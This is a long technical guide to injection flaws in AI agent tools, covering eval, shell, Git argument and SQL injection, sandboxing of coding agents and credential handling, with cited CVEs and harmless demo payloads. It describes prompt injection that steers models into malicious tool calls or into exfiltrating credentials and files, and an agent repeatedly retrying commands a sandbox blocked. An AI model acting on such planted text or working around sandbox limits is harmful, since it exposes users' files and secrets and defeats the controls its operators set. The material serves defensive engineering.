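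The list leaves out much useful work. Docker's tool treats ordinary builds, tests and scripts as unknown, so a coding agent in `balanced` mode has to ask before it runs a project's tests. The user can write a rule that permits the tests, but that rule also permits any code the test files contain.

CERT/CC recommends replacing the blocklist with a strict allowlist, running the agent in a sandbox or with the fewest possible rights, and using MS-Agent only where the content it takes in is trusted, validated or sanitised. The shop can't trust the content, because the support agent's job is to read messages from strangers. The shop would do better to give this agent a narrow tool for each job, such as `find_log`, instead of a general shell tool.

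### Evaluated code

Many programming languages have a function, often named `eval`, that runs a string as code. A program that puts an outside value into that string makes the same error as one that puts it into a shell command, though the syntax differs. The error can be just as serious because code in a general-purpose language can usually start other programs.

CVE-2026-26030, one of the two flaws that Microsoft found in Semantic Kernel, is an example. It was in a search feature of the Python version that used the framework's in-memory vector store, a small database that finds records by similarity of meaning. Microsoft's researchers demonstrated it with an agent that finds hotels. When a user asks for hotels in Paris, the model calls `search_hotels` with "Paris" as the city. The search first filters the records by city and then ranks the matches by similarity.

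By default, the framework wrote the filter as a line of Python and ran it with `eval`. The line defined a small function that takes a hotel record, `x`, and checks its city. A harmless value is enough to show the problem:

```
fixed text:  lambda x: x.city == 'VALUE'
value:       Paris' or x.city == 'Rome
result:      lambda x: x.city == 'Paris' or x.city == 'Rome'
```

The apostrophe after "Paris" closes the quoted text, and Python treats what follows as code. Here that code only adds hotels in Rome to the results.

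The framework's developers had anticipated something worse and added a validator, which parsed the line into a syntax tree and rejected anything that wasn't a single function of this form. It then searched the tree for blocklisted names, such as those of functions that run code or open files. Code that passed these checks ran in an environment without Python's built-in functions.

Microsoft's researchers got past all of these defenses and used a single prompt to open the calculator program on the machine running the agent. Their hostile code was inside a function, so it passed the check on overall form. The blocklist lacked several names that give access to the same dangerous abilities as the blocked ones. Removing the built-in functions didn't stop the attack, because even a simple Python object is linked to its type, and from there code can reach much of the rest of the language. The researchers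 also noticed that the validator examined only two kinds of node in the tree, so it would have ignored another Python notation for looking things up by name, although the attack didn't need it.

This validator was much better than a text filter because it checked the parsed code, where tricks with quotation marks couldn't hide a name. It failed because it depended on its developers listing every way to do something dangerous in Python.

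The fix in version 1.39.4 mostly replaces the blocklist with an allowlist. The validator now accepts only certain kinds of syntax, such as comparisons, logical operators, arithmetic and fixed values. It permits calls only to approved functions, and the only bare name it allows is the function's own parameter, `x` in the example. It still uses a blocklist for attributes, which forbids those that code uses to get from an object to its type. The validator can't ban all attributes, because filters need them to read fields such as `x.city`, but it could perhaps allow only the fields that the records have.

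GitLab's *CVE-2026-26030* (2026), an advisory dated 19 February, also suggests avoiding the in-memory store in production as a workaround. Upgrading doesn't reveal whether someone used the flaw earlier. Microsoft advises owners to look for unexpected programs that the agent's process started between the installation of a vulnerable version and the upgrade.

For a simple comparison, the framework didn't need to generate code from the value. A developer can write the function once and let it refer to a variable:

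```
lambda x: x.city == city
```

Python parses this line before any customer's text arrives. The function only compares the value of `city` with the record's city, so the value is never parsed as code. An argument array protects shell commands in the same way.

The same type of flaw has appeared in other languages. Spring AI, a Java framework, includes a simple vector store that evaluated filters in Spring's expression language. According to Spring's *SpEL Injection via Unescaped Filter Key in SimpleVectorStore* (2026), an attacker could run arbitrary code if an application used outside text as a filter's key, the name of the field to compare. The dangerous input in Semantic Kernel was the value, but here it was the key, so a developer who protects only values can still leave an opening.

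Pillar Security's *n8n sandbox escape* describes an attack on n8n, a workflow automation tool that evaluates users' expressions as JavaScript on its server. n8n relied mainly on a blocklist; it blocked dangerous functions, parsed each expression and rewrote suspicious parts, but the researchers still escaped the sandbox. Preventing injection was harder in n8n than in Semantic Kernel because n8n's users are supposed to write expressions, so it can't simply treat their input as data.

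### Where escaping is still needed

Escaping rewrites a value so that an interpreter reads all of it as data. It is weaker than using an argument array, because the interpreter still parses the value and the protection depends on applying exactly the right escaping rules. Sometimes a tool has no alternative because the receiving end accepts only text.

A common case involves SSH, the standard program for running commands on another machine. Even if a developer starts SSH with an argument array, so that no local shell parses the command, SSH joins the words of the remote command into one string and sends it to the other machine, where a shell normally parses it. Vulners' *CVE-2026-25157* describes a flaw of this kind in OpenClaw, a personal AI assistant. One of its functions built a shell script containing the path of the user's project and didn't properly escape the path in an error message,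 which the shell parses along with the rest of the script.

Developers should use a library function for escaping instead of writing their own. Python's is `shlex.quote`, which produces these results:

```
Ortiz; echo hello   becomes   'Ortiz; echo hello'
O'Brien             becomes   'O'"'"'Brien'
```

In the second line, `shlex.quote` closes the single quotes, adds the apostrophe inside double quotes, and reopens the single quotes. The shell joins the parts into one word. If a developer also puts single quotes around the value in the fixed text as a precaution, they cancel the ones from `shlex.quote`, and the shell again treats the semicolon in Ortiz's signature as a command separator. The function is only for Unix shells, and its output isn't safe in the Windows command prompt or in a database query.

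Besides its simple store, Spring AI supports many outside vector stores and translates a general filter into the query language of whichever one the application uses. Spring's *CVE-2026-40967* (2026) reports that several of these translators didn't properly escape keys and values, so outside text could alter the query. Because the query languages differ, an escaping rule that is correct for one store may be wrong for another, so the developers have to get each one right separately.

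## Argument injection: values read as options

git-mcp-server, an MCP server that lets agents use Git, the standard program for tracking versions of source code, has had both command injection and argument injection. GitHub's *@cyanheads/git-mcp-server vulnerable to command injection in several tools* (2025) reports that some of its tools put outside values into command strings and passed them to a shell. SentinelOne's *CVE-2025-53107* shows that version 2.1.5 fixed this by replacing `exec` with `execFile`, which takes an argument array and starts the program directly.

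That was the right repair for command injection. About fourteen months later, OSV's *git-mcp-server 2.15.1 Argument Injection via Git Ref Parameters* (2026) recorded a new flaw in versions up to 2.15.3. Three of the server's tools didn't check whether a value began with a hyphen, so an outsider could make Git write files outside the repository, anywhere the server's process could write.

### How a program finds its options

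A program receives its arguments as a list of strings. The list doesn't show which strings the developer wrote or which ones the developer meant as options. The program identifies options mostly by their first character, and it usually treats a string that starts with a hyphen as an option.

Putting the outside value last may not prevent argument injection, because some Git commands accept options after other arguments, according to Git's manual. Many Git commands also accept shortened options, so a filter that looks for the full spelling can miss them. For example, `--amen` works as `--amend` as long as no other option starts the same way.

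Many options only change what a program displays, but some make it change files or start other programs. Git can write its output to a file. `find`, which searches directories, can delete the files it finds or start another program for each one. These options are useful to a person at a keyboard, who already has the right to delete files and start programs. They become dangerous when an outsider can choose the option and the program runs with somebody else's rights.

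The problem is older than AI agents. Forgejo's *[security] Gitea < 1.17.3 git option injection explained* describes a case from 2022 in Gitea, a program for hosting code on a website. Gitea took the name of a branch (a named line of development) from the web address and passed it to `git log --graph`. If the name was `-h`, Git treated it as an option.

### The diff tool in the official Git server

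Anthropic maintains `mcp-server-git`, the official Git server for MCP. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s official Git MCP server hit by chained flaws* (2026), it is meant to show developers how to give agents safe access to Git repositories. Its `git_diff` tool shows line-by-line differences from the branch or commit (a saved version) that the model passes in the `target` argument.

The security company Cyata found an argument injection flaw in this tool, now registered as CVE-2025-68144. Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server* prints the code, which looked like this without its type labels:

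```
def git_diff(repo, target, context_lines=3):
    return repo.git.diff(f"--unified={context_lines}", target)
```

`repo.git.diff` looks like an ordinary Python function, but it belongs to GitPython, a library that starts the `git` program with an argument array. No shell is involved. The commands below show a normal value and a value that isn't a branch name:

```
target:   main
command:  ["git", "diff", "--unified=3", "main"]

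target:   --output=hello.txt
command:  ["git", "diff", "--unified=3", "--output=hello.txt"]
```

Git reads the second command as having two options and no branch. The `--output` option sends the result to a file instead of the screen. Without a branch to compare against, Git looks only for changes that the user hasn't yet staged (marked for the next commit). Often there are none, so the result is empty, and Git creates an empty `hello.txt` or, if the file already exists, erases its contents.

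An attacker could name any file that the server's process could write to. Cyata's example is a shell settings file in the user's home directory. Cyata calls the effect file deletion, although an empty file remains. Hostile text in a project's README or in a bug report could lead the model to fill in `target` this way.

The tool's description gives little indication of the danger. Glama's *git_diff*, a page in a directory of MCP servers, shows that the repaired tool is labeled read-only and non-destructive, which would have been false for the old code. The schema still requires only that `target` be a string.

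The other outside value in the command, `context_lines`, sets how many unchanged lines Git shows around each change. It didn't create the same vulnerability because the schema requires an integer and the code attaches the value to `--unified=`. Git reads whatever follows the equals sign as part of that option.

The repair added two checks before the call to Git:

```
if target.startswith("-"):
    raise BadName(...)
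repo.rev_parse(target)
```

The first check rejects any value that starts with a hyphen. The second looks the value up in the repository and raises an error unless it names a real Git object, such as a commit. GitLab's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025) reports that `git_checkout`, which switches branches, had the same flaw and received the same fix.

The first check is still needed alongside the second. A repository wouldn't normally have a branch called `--output=hello.txt`, but according to a comment in the code, someone could create one, for instance by tampering with the repository's files. The second check's lookup would then succeed, and Git would still treat the name as an option.

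In January 2026 a project member, olaservo (2026), pointed out that the server's own branch-creation tool, `git_create_branch`, still accepted names with a leading hyphen. olaservo considered this a minor gap because the repaired tools already refused those names. If the repair had consisted only of the lookup, an attacker could perhaps have created such a branch with one tool and passed its name to Git with another.

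### How the flaw was reported and fixed

Cyata reported its findings through HackerOne, a service that companies use to receive reports of security flaws. The first report described two problems other than the argument injection. The server never enforced a user's setting that limited it to one repository. Its `git_init` tool could also turn any folder into a repository, after which other tools could read the folder's files into the model's input.

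| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 June 2025 | Cyata submits the first report |
| 25 June 2025 | The report receives the status "informative", which means that no fix is planned |
| 6 July 2025 | Cyata submits a second report, with the argument injection and a way to run code |
| 24 July 2025 | Anthropic reopens the report |
| 10 September 2025 | Anthropic accepts the report |
| 17 December 2025 | The flaws receive three CVE numbers, and the developers commit a fix |
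| 20 January 2026 | Cyata publishes its account |

Cyata's first report failed, so its researchers went back to the code to look for a more direct impact and found the argument injection. The problems in the first report were also real, and two of the three CVE numbers cover them. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp-Server-Git package* shows that the developers removed `git_init` in version 2025.9.25 and began enforcing the repository limit in 2025.12.18.

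On its own, the argument injection in `git_diff` only overwrote files. The code execution that news coverage often emphasised required `git_init` and a second tool that could write files, such as Anthropic's filesystem server. Together, these let an attacker set up a repository whose configuration made Git run a command when it staged a file.

The fix came 164 days after the second report. TechRadar's *Anthropic's official Git MCP server had some worrying security flaws* reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaws. The official CVE record may give the wrong version number for the fix. MITRE's record for CVE-2025-68144 (2025), whose text was written before the release, lists 2025.12.17, while Cyata and GitLab both list 2025.12.18.

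### Where command injection ends

CAI, short for Cybersecurity AI, is a framework for building agents that do security work. Its `find_file` tool combined a shell string with a free-form field for options. OSV's *GHSA-jfpc-wj3m-qw2m* (2026), which covers the flaw registered as CVE-2026-25130, shows the code. The essential lines are:

```
command = f'find {file_path} {args}'
run_command(command)
```

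`run_command` passes the string to a shell, so a `file_path` such as `logs; echo hello` would inject a command. Passing the arguments as an array would prevent this.

Suppose the developers had switched to an array. The `args` field is supposed to hold several options, so their code would have needed to split it at the spaces to keep the tool working:

```
args:     -exec echo hello ;
command:  ["find", "logs", "-exec", "echo", "hello", ";"]
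```

`find` would now run `echo` once for every file or folder it found, without using a shell. This is argument injection. The semicolon serves a different purpose here, marking the end of the command that follows `-exec`.

A developer can tell the two flaws apart by asking whether the attack would still work without the shell. The attack that OSV describes would, because it uses `find`'s `-exec` option and the shell only passes the options to `find`. OSV calls the flaw command injection "through argument injection", which is fair, since the injected option runs a command.

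The GNU project, which maintains the most common version of `find`, says in *11.2 Security Considerations for find* that the program normally assumes its command line expresses what the user had in mind. The `args` field broke that assumption because a web page could influence the model that filled it in.

CAI also treated `find` as a safe command and ran `find_file` without asking the user. Approving a program by name doesn't limit what its options do. In OSV's example, hidden text on a web page steers the agent towards `find_file` and away from CAI's general command tool. The flaw affected versions up to 0.5.10. When the advisory appeared on 30 January 2026, the developers had written a patch but hadn't released it on PyPI, the main source of Python packages.

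### The "--" separator

Many programs accept two hyphens on their own as a sign that no more options follow. This is enough to fix the shop's log search:

```
["grep", "-r", "--", name]
```

If a customer signs a ticket `--version`, grep now searches for that text. The `--` separator has to go before the outside value, and the argument array is still needed. The old git-mcp-server had `--` before the file names in one of its commands, but the command was a shell string, so the shell would have acted on a semicolon in a file name before Git received anything.

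Git is harder to protect because many of its commands already use `--` to separate branches and commits from file paths. For example, `git diff HEAD --` compares files with the latest commit, which Git calls `HEAD`, while `git diff -- HEAD` looks for changes in a file named `HEAD`. Putting `--` before `target` in `mcp-server-git` would have broken the tool, because Git would have treated every branch name as a file path. Putting it after `target` would still have let Git read `target` as an option.

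Git added a second separator for these commands, `--end-of-options`, in 2019. Support arrived gradually, and `git checkout` rejected it until version 2.43.1 in February 2024. A server that runs on its users' machines may encounter older versions of Git, so rejecting values that start with a hyphen is more reliable.

GNU's *2.2 Starting points* explains that the `--` separator doesn't really work with `find`. `find` reads folder names until it reaches a string that looks like part of its search expression, and those strings also start with a hyphen. It would therefore still treat a folder called `-delete` as an instruction to delete files. One version of `find` in BusyBox, a compact set of Unix tools, rejected `--` altogether, according to a bug report quoted by Schwartz (2018), in *[BUG] 'find' does not support '--'*.

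GNU recommends putting `./` before a doubtful path, or using an absolute path, which starts with a slash. `./-delete` means the same folder as `-delete` but doesn't start with a hyphen. GNU's version of `find` can also read the folder names from a file, where they can't be confused with options, though other versions may not. The `./` prefix works only for paths, because adding it to a branch name or a customer's name changes the meaning.

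### Typed fields and checks of meaning

No separator would have saved CAI's `args` field, because its purpose was to carry options. The developers could have replaced it with a separate field for each thing the agent needs to specify. A safer `find_file` might take a folder, a maximum depth and a file name:

```
["find", "./" + folder, "-maxdepth", str(depth), "-name", filename]
```

The schema can require `depth` to be an integer. `find` treats the string after `-name` as the name to look for, even if it starts with a hyphen. The model can't add `-exec` because the code has no field for it. This also means the agent can't search by date or size until a developer adds a field. The code also needs to check the folder, since a path containing `..` can still lead somewhere the developer didn't intend.

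Some developers keep a general options field and block the dangerous options. *fix(security): expand git argument sanitization (#523)*, a change to one agent's Git tool, shows how much maintenance this takes. The change added several entries to the blocklist, including options that choose an editor or alter Git's configuration. It also extended the filter, which only the checkout tool had used, to two more tools. Even a complete list could become outdated when Git adds an option.

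A check of meaning, such as the lookup in `mcp-server-git`, tests whether a value names something real. It catches misspelled branches as well as many attacks. But if a developer does the lookup by running `git rev-parse` with the untrusted name as an argument, that command creates another place for argument injection. Git's manual advises using `--end-of-options` there. The lookup also doesn't check permission, so Ortiz could still supply another customer's real name.

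### Library calls in place of programs

A tool can avoid option parsing by using a library that does the work itself. The developer passes the branch name or file path to a function as a value, so there is no command line. GitPython has some functions of this kind, alongside others that run `git`.

The official Git server used a library function in `git_add`, the tool that stages files, but according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-27735* (2026), the function didn't check that relative paths stayed inside the repository. An agent could stage a private file from elsewhere on the machine, and a later commit and push could send it to an outside server. The `git` program does make this check, so version 2026.1.14 fixed the flaw by going back to the program. That change means handling option parsing again, though for `git add` the ordinary `--` separator is enough.

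For the shop's log search, a library is probably the better choice. The folder is fixed, so the tool has no outside path to check, and a few lines of Python can search each log for the customer's name. This may be slower than grep on very large logs, but a leading hyphen in the name would have no special meaning.

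## What an injected command can reach on the machine

Suppose the shop still uses the old `find_log`, which puts the customer's name directly into a shell command, and a ticket makes the shell run a second command. The operating system starts the second command the same way it starts grep, with nearly all the access the tool has.

On Linux and macOS, the injected command runs under the tool's account, so it may be able to open files where other programs have saved keys and logins. It also starts in the tool's current folder and gets a copy of the tool's environment variables, named strings that programs use to pass on settings. Network access usually doesn't depend on the account, so the command can contact anything the machine can, including internal services that an outsider couldn't reach directly. If a database server starts a command, that command runs under the server's account.

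Developers often keep passwords in environment variables. If one MCP server offers both of the shop's tools, its environment might hold the database password for `run_sql`. A command injected through `find_log` could read the password and log in to the database, even if `run_sql` had no flaw of its own. Python lets the developer start grep with a smaller environment:

```
subprocess.run(["grep", "-r", "--", name], env={"PATH": "/usr/bin"})
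```

This keeps the password out of grep's environment. But on Linux, a process can normally read the starting environment of other processes running under the same account, so the password is safer in a separate server that runs under a different account.

### Four ways to run `find_log`

The table shows what one injected command could do if the shop ran the same flawed tool in four different ways.

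| How the tool runs | Read | Change | Contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own account | The developer's files, including saved keys and logins | Anything the developer can edit | The internet and the shop's internal network |
| Root in a container | Everything in the container and in folders shared with it | The same, except folders shared as read-only | Whatever the container's network allows, often the whole internet |
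| Dedicated account | The logs, and files that every account may read | Its own files and temporary files | The same as the developer, unless a firewall rule blocks it |
| Sandbox with no network | The logs, and whatever else the rules allow | A temporary folder at most | Nothing over the network |

Coding agents usually start out with the developer's account. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* describes them as running command-line tools with the user's permissions. An injected command with those permissions can do lasting damage. For example, it could edit a shell settings file, and the change would take effect the next time the developer opened a terminal, even long after the agent had finished.

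Root inside a container can be less dangerous than an ordinary account outside it. The bytebot flaw gave an attacker root only inside the container. If the shop shares nothing with the container except a read-only folder of logs, an injected command can copy the logs to an outside server and ruin the container, which the shop can rebuild. An ordinary account inside the container would be safer still, because an attacker with root has more ways to attack the host system.

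A dedicated account protects the developer's keys only if the developer's file permissions exclude other accounts. It doesn't stop an injected command from sending the logs elsewhere.

Even without network access, the injected command can read the logs and print them. `find_log` returns to the model whatever its commands print, and the model drafts a reply to the customer. The shop's email to that customer could therefore include other customers' log entries. The sandbox can't prevent this, so someone has to check the tool's output or the reply.

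### Separate accounts

The Windows sandbox for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, shows what a separate account can and can't do. Wiesen describes two versions of the sandbox in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*.

The first version ran commands under the developer's account, but Windows allowed a write only if both the developer and a special sandbox identity had permission. Codex gave that identity access to little more than the project folder. To block the network, the sandbox set environment variables that sent web traffic to a dead address. Many tools use those variables, but any program can open its own connection without them, so Wiesen judged the block too weak.

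Windows Firewall could block connections properly, but its rules couldn't target the sandbox identity. A rule against Python would also have blocked the developer's own Python programs. The second version therefore creates two local accounts, one with network access and one without, and a firewall rule blocks all outgoing traffic from the offline account. The setup needs administrator rights.

A coding agent needs to read the developer's files, but the new accounts couldn't, so the setup grants them read access to common folders, including the developer's profile. The design restricts writing and network traffic much more than reading. An injected command running under the offline account might still find a key in the profile folder, but it couldn't send the key anywhere directly.

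### Rules on files and system calls

A program opens files, starts other programs and connects to networks by making system calls, which are requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Several kinds of sandbox work by restricting these requests.

On macOS, agents mostly use Seatbelt to sandbox commands. The agent starts a command with a profile that lists what it may read, write and contact, and the kernel applies the profile to that command and every process it starts. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland) says that Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, chose Seatbelt because containers would have limited the agent to Linux programs, and virtual machines started too slowly and used too much memory. Apple deprecated Seatbelt in 2016, but major applications such as Chrome still depend on it.

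Linux has several mechanisms for restricting a process. Seccomp filters system calls by type, so it can forbid a process from attaching a new disk, for example. It's poorly suited to rules about particular files because the filter receives only the memory address of a file's path, not the path itself. For those rules, a process can use Landlock to give up access to all but certain folders, and neither the process nor its children can regain that access. Cursor uses seccomp and Landlock together.

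Bubblewrap runs a command with access to only the folders the agent has chosen, some of them read-only, and can give it a private network with no outside connection. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses Bubblewrap on Linux and lets commands reach the outside only through a proxy, a program that checks each destination and forwards permitted traffic.

All of these sandboxes share the machine's kernel, so a flaw in the kernel could let a command out. Exceptions to a sandbox's restrictions can also weaken it. Anthropic warns that access to the Docker socket, the connection through which programs control Docker, effectively gives a command access to the whole host. Docker can start a new container with any of the host's folders inside it. Yet Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI* tells users who run that agent inside a container to share this socket with it, because the agent needs it to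 start a second container as its sandbox. Sharing the socket makes the outer container a much weaker barrier.

Putting one sandbox inside another can cause problems. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agents with AI Workbench* notes that bubblewrap can do less inside a container, and that Cursor's approach needs host support that may be unavailable in a container.

### Containers and virtual machines

An ordinary container has its own files, process list and network settings but uses the host's kernel. The protection it provides depends largely on what the developer shares with it and whether its network is open.

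gVisor puts another layer in between. It intercepts the container's system calls and handles them in a separate kernel that runs as an ordinary program, so the command has much less direct contact with the host's kernel. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the company's chat service, claude.ai, runs code in gVisor containers on its own servers, with files that last for one session.

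Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs code on the user's computer inside a virtual machine, which has its own kernel. That code can access only the folder the user selects and a settings folder. An injected command could damage files in the selected folder, but to reach files outside these two folders, it would have to break out of the virtual machine or use a function that crosses its boundary.

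This protection made problems harder to see and fix. Companies' security software couldn't look inside the virtual machine, and any failure during the virtual machine's startup made Cowork unusable. Anthropic moved the component that communicates with the model back to the host and kept code execution in the virtual machine. Codex's developers rejected Windows Sandbox, a small disposable virtual machine, because Codex needs the developer's actual files and tools and Windows Home doesn't include Windows Sandbox.

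### What coding agents do by default

OpenAI applies Codex's sandbox automatically in the default permissions mode. Anthropic, Google, GitHub (*Configuring local sandbox settings*) and Kilo (*Sandboxing*) leave theirs off until the user or an administrator turns them on. The last three columns of the table show the default limits once a sandbox is on.

| Agent | Sandbox at first | Commands can write to | Commands can read | Network |
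|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | On | Project and temporary folders | Nearly all the user's files | Off |
| Claude Code | Off | Project and temporary folders | Most of the computer | New domains need approval |
| GitHub Copilot app | Off | Project folder | Project folder and folders the user adds | On |
| Gemini CLI on macOS | Off | Project folder | Most files | On |
| Kilo | Off | Folders on a list | All the user's files | Off |

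The code editor Zed turns its sandbox on by default and blocks network requests and writes outside the project. Copilot's sandbox is newer than most, and GitHub (2026) opened it for public preview on 2 June 2026.

Broad read access with an open network is the weakest combination in the table, because an injected command can find a key and send it out. Gemini CLI's default macOS profile protects a developer's files from damage but does little to prevent theft. Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* similarly warns that turning on the sandbox in VS Code, its code editor, doesn't block outgoing connections.

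Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands, but local MCP servers run outside it with the user's full access. If the shop offered `find_log` through such a server, none of the limits in the Claude Code row would apply to a command injected into it. Anthropic recommends running the whole Claude Code process in a container or similar boundary to cover its servers too. When the user turns on the sandbox in Copilot's command-line version, it covers MCP servers by default.

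The published measurements are mostly about interruptions. Anthropic found that Claude Code's users approved roughly 93% of permission requests, and that sandboxing reduced the number of requests by 84%. Betts and colleagues report that sandboxed agents in Cursor stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones, and that a third of requests on supported platforms use the sandbox. Most commands are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people approve carelessly. But Anthropic also saw users pay less attention as requests accumulated, and people who see fewer requests can examine each one better. None of these figures measures how many attacks a sandbox stopped.

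### A helper function that crossed the boundary

CVE-2026-25592 is the second flaw that Microsoft's researchers found in Semantic Kernel. One of the framework's plugins lets an agent run Python in an isolated cloud sandbox with its own files. Code in the sandbox can't access the host, the machine where the agent runs.

The plugin also has helper functions that run on the host and move files in and out of the sandbox. In the .NET version, the developers had accidentally given the download function, `DownloadFileAsync`, the label that tells Semantic Kernel to offer a function to the model as a tool. Its `localFilePath` argument sets where on the host it saves the file, and the function didn't check this path.

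Hostile text could therefore lead the model to create a file in the sandbox and have the helper save it anywhere on the host that the agent's process could write to, including places from which the system would later run it. The host wrote the file with its own rights, to a path the model supplied. The cloud sandbox itself had no flaw. This makes the helper a confused deputy much like Hardy's compiler, which also wrote to a file that someone else had named.

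The developers fixed the flaw mainly by removing the label, so the model can no longer call the function. They also added a check for programs that call it directly. The check resolves the path to its full form, which exposes tricks such as `..`, then requires the path to be inside a permitted folder. NVD's *CVE-2026-25592 Detail* lists version 1.71.0 as the first fixed release. For users who can't upgrade, it suggests a filter that compares the path with a list of permitted ones before the function runs. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-25592* (2026) rates the flaw's severity 9.9 out of 10.

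In both the Python and .NET versions, the upload function accepted any path on the host, so it could copy a private key into the sandbox. Microsoft added similar path checks for uploads, but developers have to turn them on.

Claude Cowork's network proxy allowed traffic to Anthropic's own service because the product needs it. An outside researcher reported a case in which a malicious file in the user's folder contained instructions and an attacker's access key. Claude used the key to upload other files from the folder to the attacker's Anthropic account, and the proxy let them through because it allowed that destination. Anthropic concluded that allowing a domain grants access to every function available there. The proxy now also requires the virtual machine's own session token, so a request with someone else's key fails.

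A sandboxed command might also write a file that later runs outside the sandbox. For example, Git can run small programs called hooks from the project's `.git` folder when a developer makes a commit, and a sandboxed command could add one if it can write there. Zed forbids writing to `.git` for this reason, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes the folder as read-only for Codex, and Claude Code protects the hooks inside it. GitHub's command-line agent, by contrast, gives its sandboxed commands read and write access to the whole folder by default, because Git operations such as commits need it.

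### Credentials

In an Anthropic test in February 2026, a researcher sent an employee a prompt that looked like ordinary work but included a step to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The instructions came from the user, so the model had little reason to refuse. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and outgoing traffic would have prevented this. An injected command is even harder to stop because it can read and send credentials without the model taking part.

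The simplest protection is to keep secrets out of the tool's environment. Codex's cloud version uses secrets to install a project's dependencies, then removes the secrets before the agent starts work. Claude Code can delete chosen environment variables and block chosen files, but it has no built-in list of credential files, so users have to name each one and may forget some.

If a tool does need a credential, the developer can limit its rights and lifetime. Claude Cowork's virtual machine gets a token with reduced rights for a single session, and Anthropic can cancel it without affecting the user's own login. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends a separate key for the program that connects a sandbox to the company's agent service. Code in the sandbox can read this key, but the key authorises only such connections. A thief can still use a stolen token immediately, but a short lifetime limits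 how long it remains useful, and narrow rights limit what the thief can do in that time.

A credential broker goes further by keeping the key outside the sandbox and adding it to requests on the way out. Copilot's command-line version does this for GitHub logins, roughly as follows:

```
token the command sees:      a placeholder
request to api.github.com:   the broker inserts the real token
request to another website:  the broker doesn't insert it
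```

An injected command that copies the placeholder can't use it elsewhere. But while the command runs, it can still send requests through the broker, which adds the real token to them. It might therefore delete a branch even though it can't steal the token. GitHub limits this risk for Git by supplying the token only for the original repository, and a token with fewer rights would limit it further.

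Exceptions can weaken a sandbox. By default, Copilot's sandbox lets commands read the settings of developer tools, including tokens that package managers have stored there. Builds often need those settings, so a user who turns this access off has to grant access to the necessary folders one by one.

### What isolation costs

Many ordinary development tasks need access that a sandbox removes. Docker doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox. Most database drivers can't connect from inside it either, even to a permitted host, because they don't use the proxy. If a Copilot user withholds the GitHub login, the agent may be unable to push a branch or open a pull request.

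Agents therefore provide ways to run commands outside the sandbox. A Claude Code user can list commands to exempt, but Anthropic warns that if the list includes a script in the project folder, Claude can edit the script and then run it with the user's full access. By default, Claude can also ask to retry a blocked command without the sandbox. Users who approve nearly every request will probably approve many of these too. Betts and colleagues also found that Cursor's agent kept repeating commands the sandbox had blocked until the developers made the error message explain which restriction was responsible.

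The products also differ in what they do when the sandbox can't start. Claude Code runs commands without it unless the user changes a setting, which keeps the agent working but can leave developers with less protection than they expect. Kilo and the Copilot app refuse to run the command.

The choice is much easier for `find_log` than for a coding agent, because `find_log` only needs to read one folder of logs and start one program. It needs no network access, secrets or write permission, so the shop can give it its own account and a strict sandbox with almost no loss of function. `run_sql` needs a database connection and a login, so a sandbox can stop it from contacting anything else but can't make its queries safe.

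## SQL injection: fixed queries and whole queries

In a fixed-query SQL tool, the developer writes the query and the model only fills in a value, such as an order number. In a whole-query tool, such as the shop's `run_sql`, the model writes the entire query. Developers have had a reliable way to prevent SQL injection in fixed queries for decades, but it gives `run_sql` almost no protection.

### Bound parameters

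Suppose the shop adds a fixed-query tool called `order_status`. An unsafe version would join the order number to the query text, which is how "4417 OR id = 4418" returned two orders in the earlier example. A safe version passes the query and the value separately:

```
db.execute("SELECT status FROM orders WHERE id = ?", [order_id])
```

The question mark is a placeholder, and the value that fills it is a bound parameter. The database parses the query before it receives the value, and parsing determines which table to read and which column to compare. The database can then only compare the value with `id`. In Su and Wassermann's terms, the value always has its own node in the parse tree.

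If Ortiz supplies "4417 OR id = 4418" now, PostgreSQL, SQLite and MySQL don't return order 4418. PostgreSQL reports an error because the text isn't a number, and SQLite finds no matching order. MySQL converts the text to a number by reading its leading digits, so it returns order 4417.

Like an argument array, a bound parameter doesn't depend on recognising dangerous characters, and a search for O'Brien works normally. Some database libraries only imitate binding. They escape the value and insert it into the query themselves, so their protection is only as good as their escaping rules.

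Binding doesn't check what a value means. Ortiz can still ask for order 4418 by supplying just that number. In a search that uses SQL's `LIKE`, a percent sign matches any text, so a customer who signs a ticket "%" could match every name in the table.

### Names that need an allowlist

A placeholder can stand for a value but not for the name of a table, column or database. The database needs those names to parse and plan the query. Without the table's name, for example, it can't check whether the table has a `status` column. Most databases therefore reject `SELECT * FROM ?` as a syntax error.

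If a tool has to let the model choose a table, the developer can compare the name with an allowlist:

```
if table not in ("orders", "deliveries"):
    raise ValueError("unknown table")
db.execute(f"SELECT * FROM {table} LIMIT 10")
```

The last line joins the name to the query text. This is normally unsafe, but here only two strings can reach that line, and the developer wrote both. Escaping the name would also prevent injection, but it would let an outsider choose any table the connection can read. The developer of a general-purpose MCP server can't know its users' table names in advance, so the server could check the name against the database's own list of tables and let the owner exclude some of them.

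The open-source server mysql-mcp-server had an injection flaw in its `read_resource` function, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-11529* (2026). Besides tools, MCP servers can offer resources, which an application reads by giving an address. An attacker who controlled the address could inject SQL. A developer who reviewed only the server's tools could easily have missed the flaw. Neither GitLab nor OSV's *CVE-2026-11529* (2026) specifies which part of the query the address filled. It was probably a table name, in which case a bound parameter wouldn't have worked. OSV lists versions 0.2.0 to 0.2.2 as affected, and version 0.3.0 fixes the flaw.

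The MCP server for Apache Doris, a database for analysing large amounts of data, had much more protection. Akamai, a network and security company, found the flaw registered as CVE-2025-66335 while reviewing official MCP servers. The Doris server verified each user's login token, assigned the user a clearance level and ran a validator on queries. But its `exec_query` function also took a database name in a separate field, `db_name`, and put that name in front of the query without checking it. The sketch below assumes that the name follows `USE`, the command that selects a database:

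```
db_name:  shop; SELECT 'hello'
query:    SELECT status FROM orders
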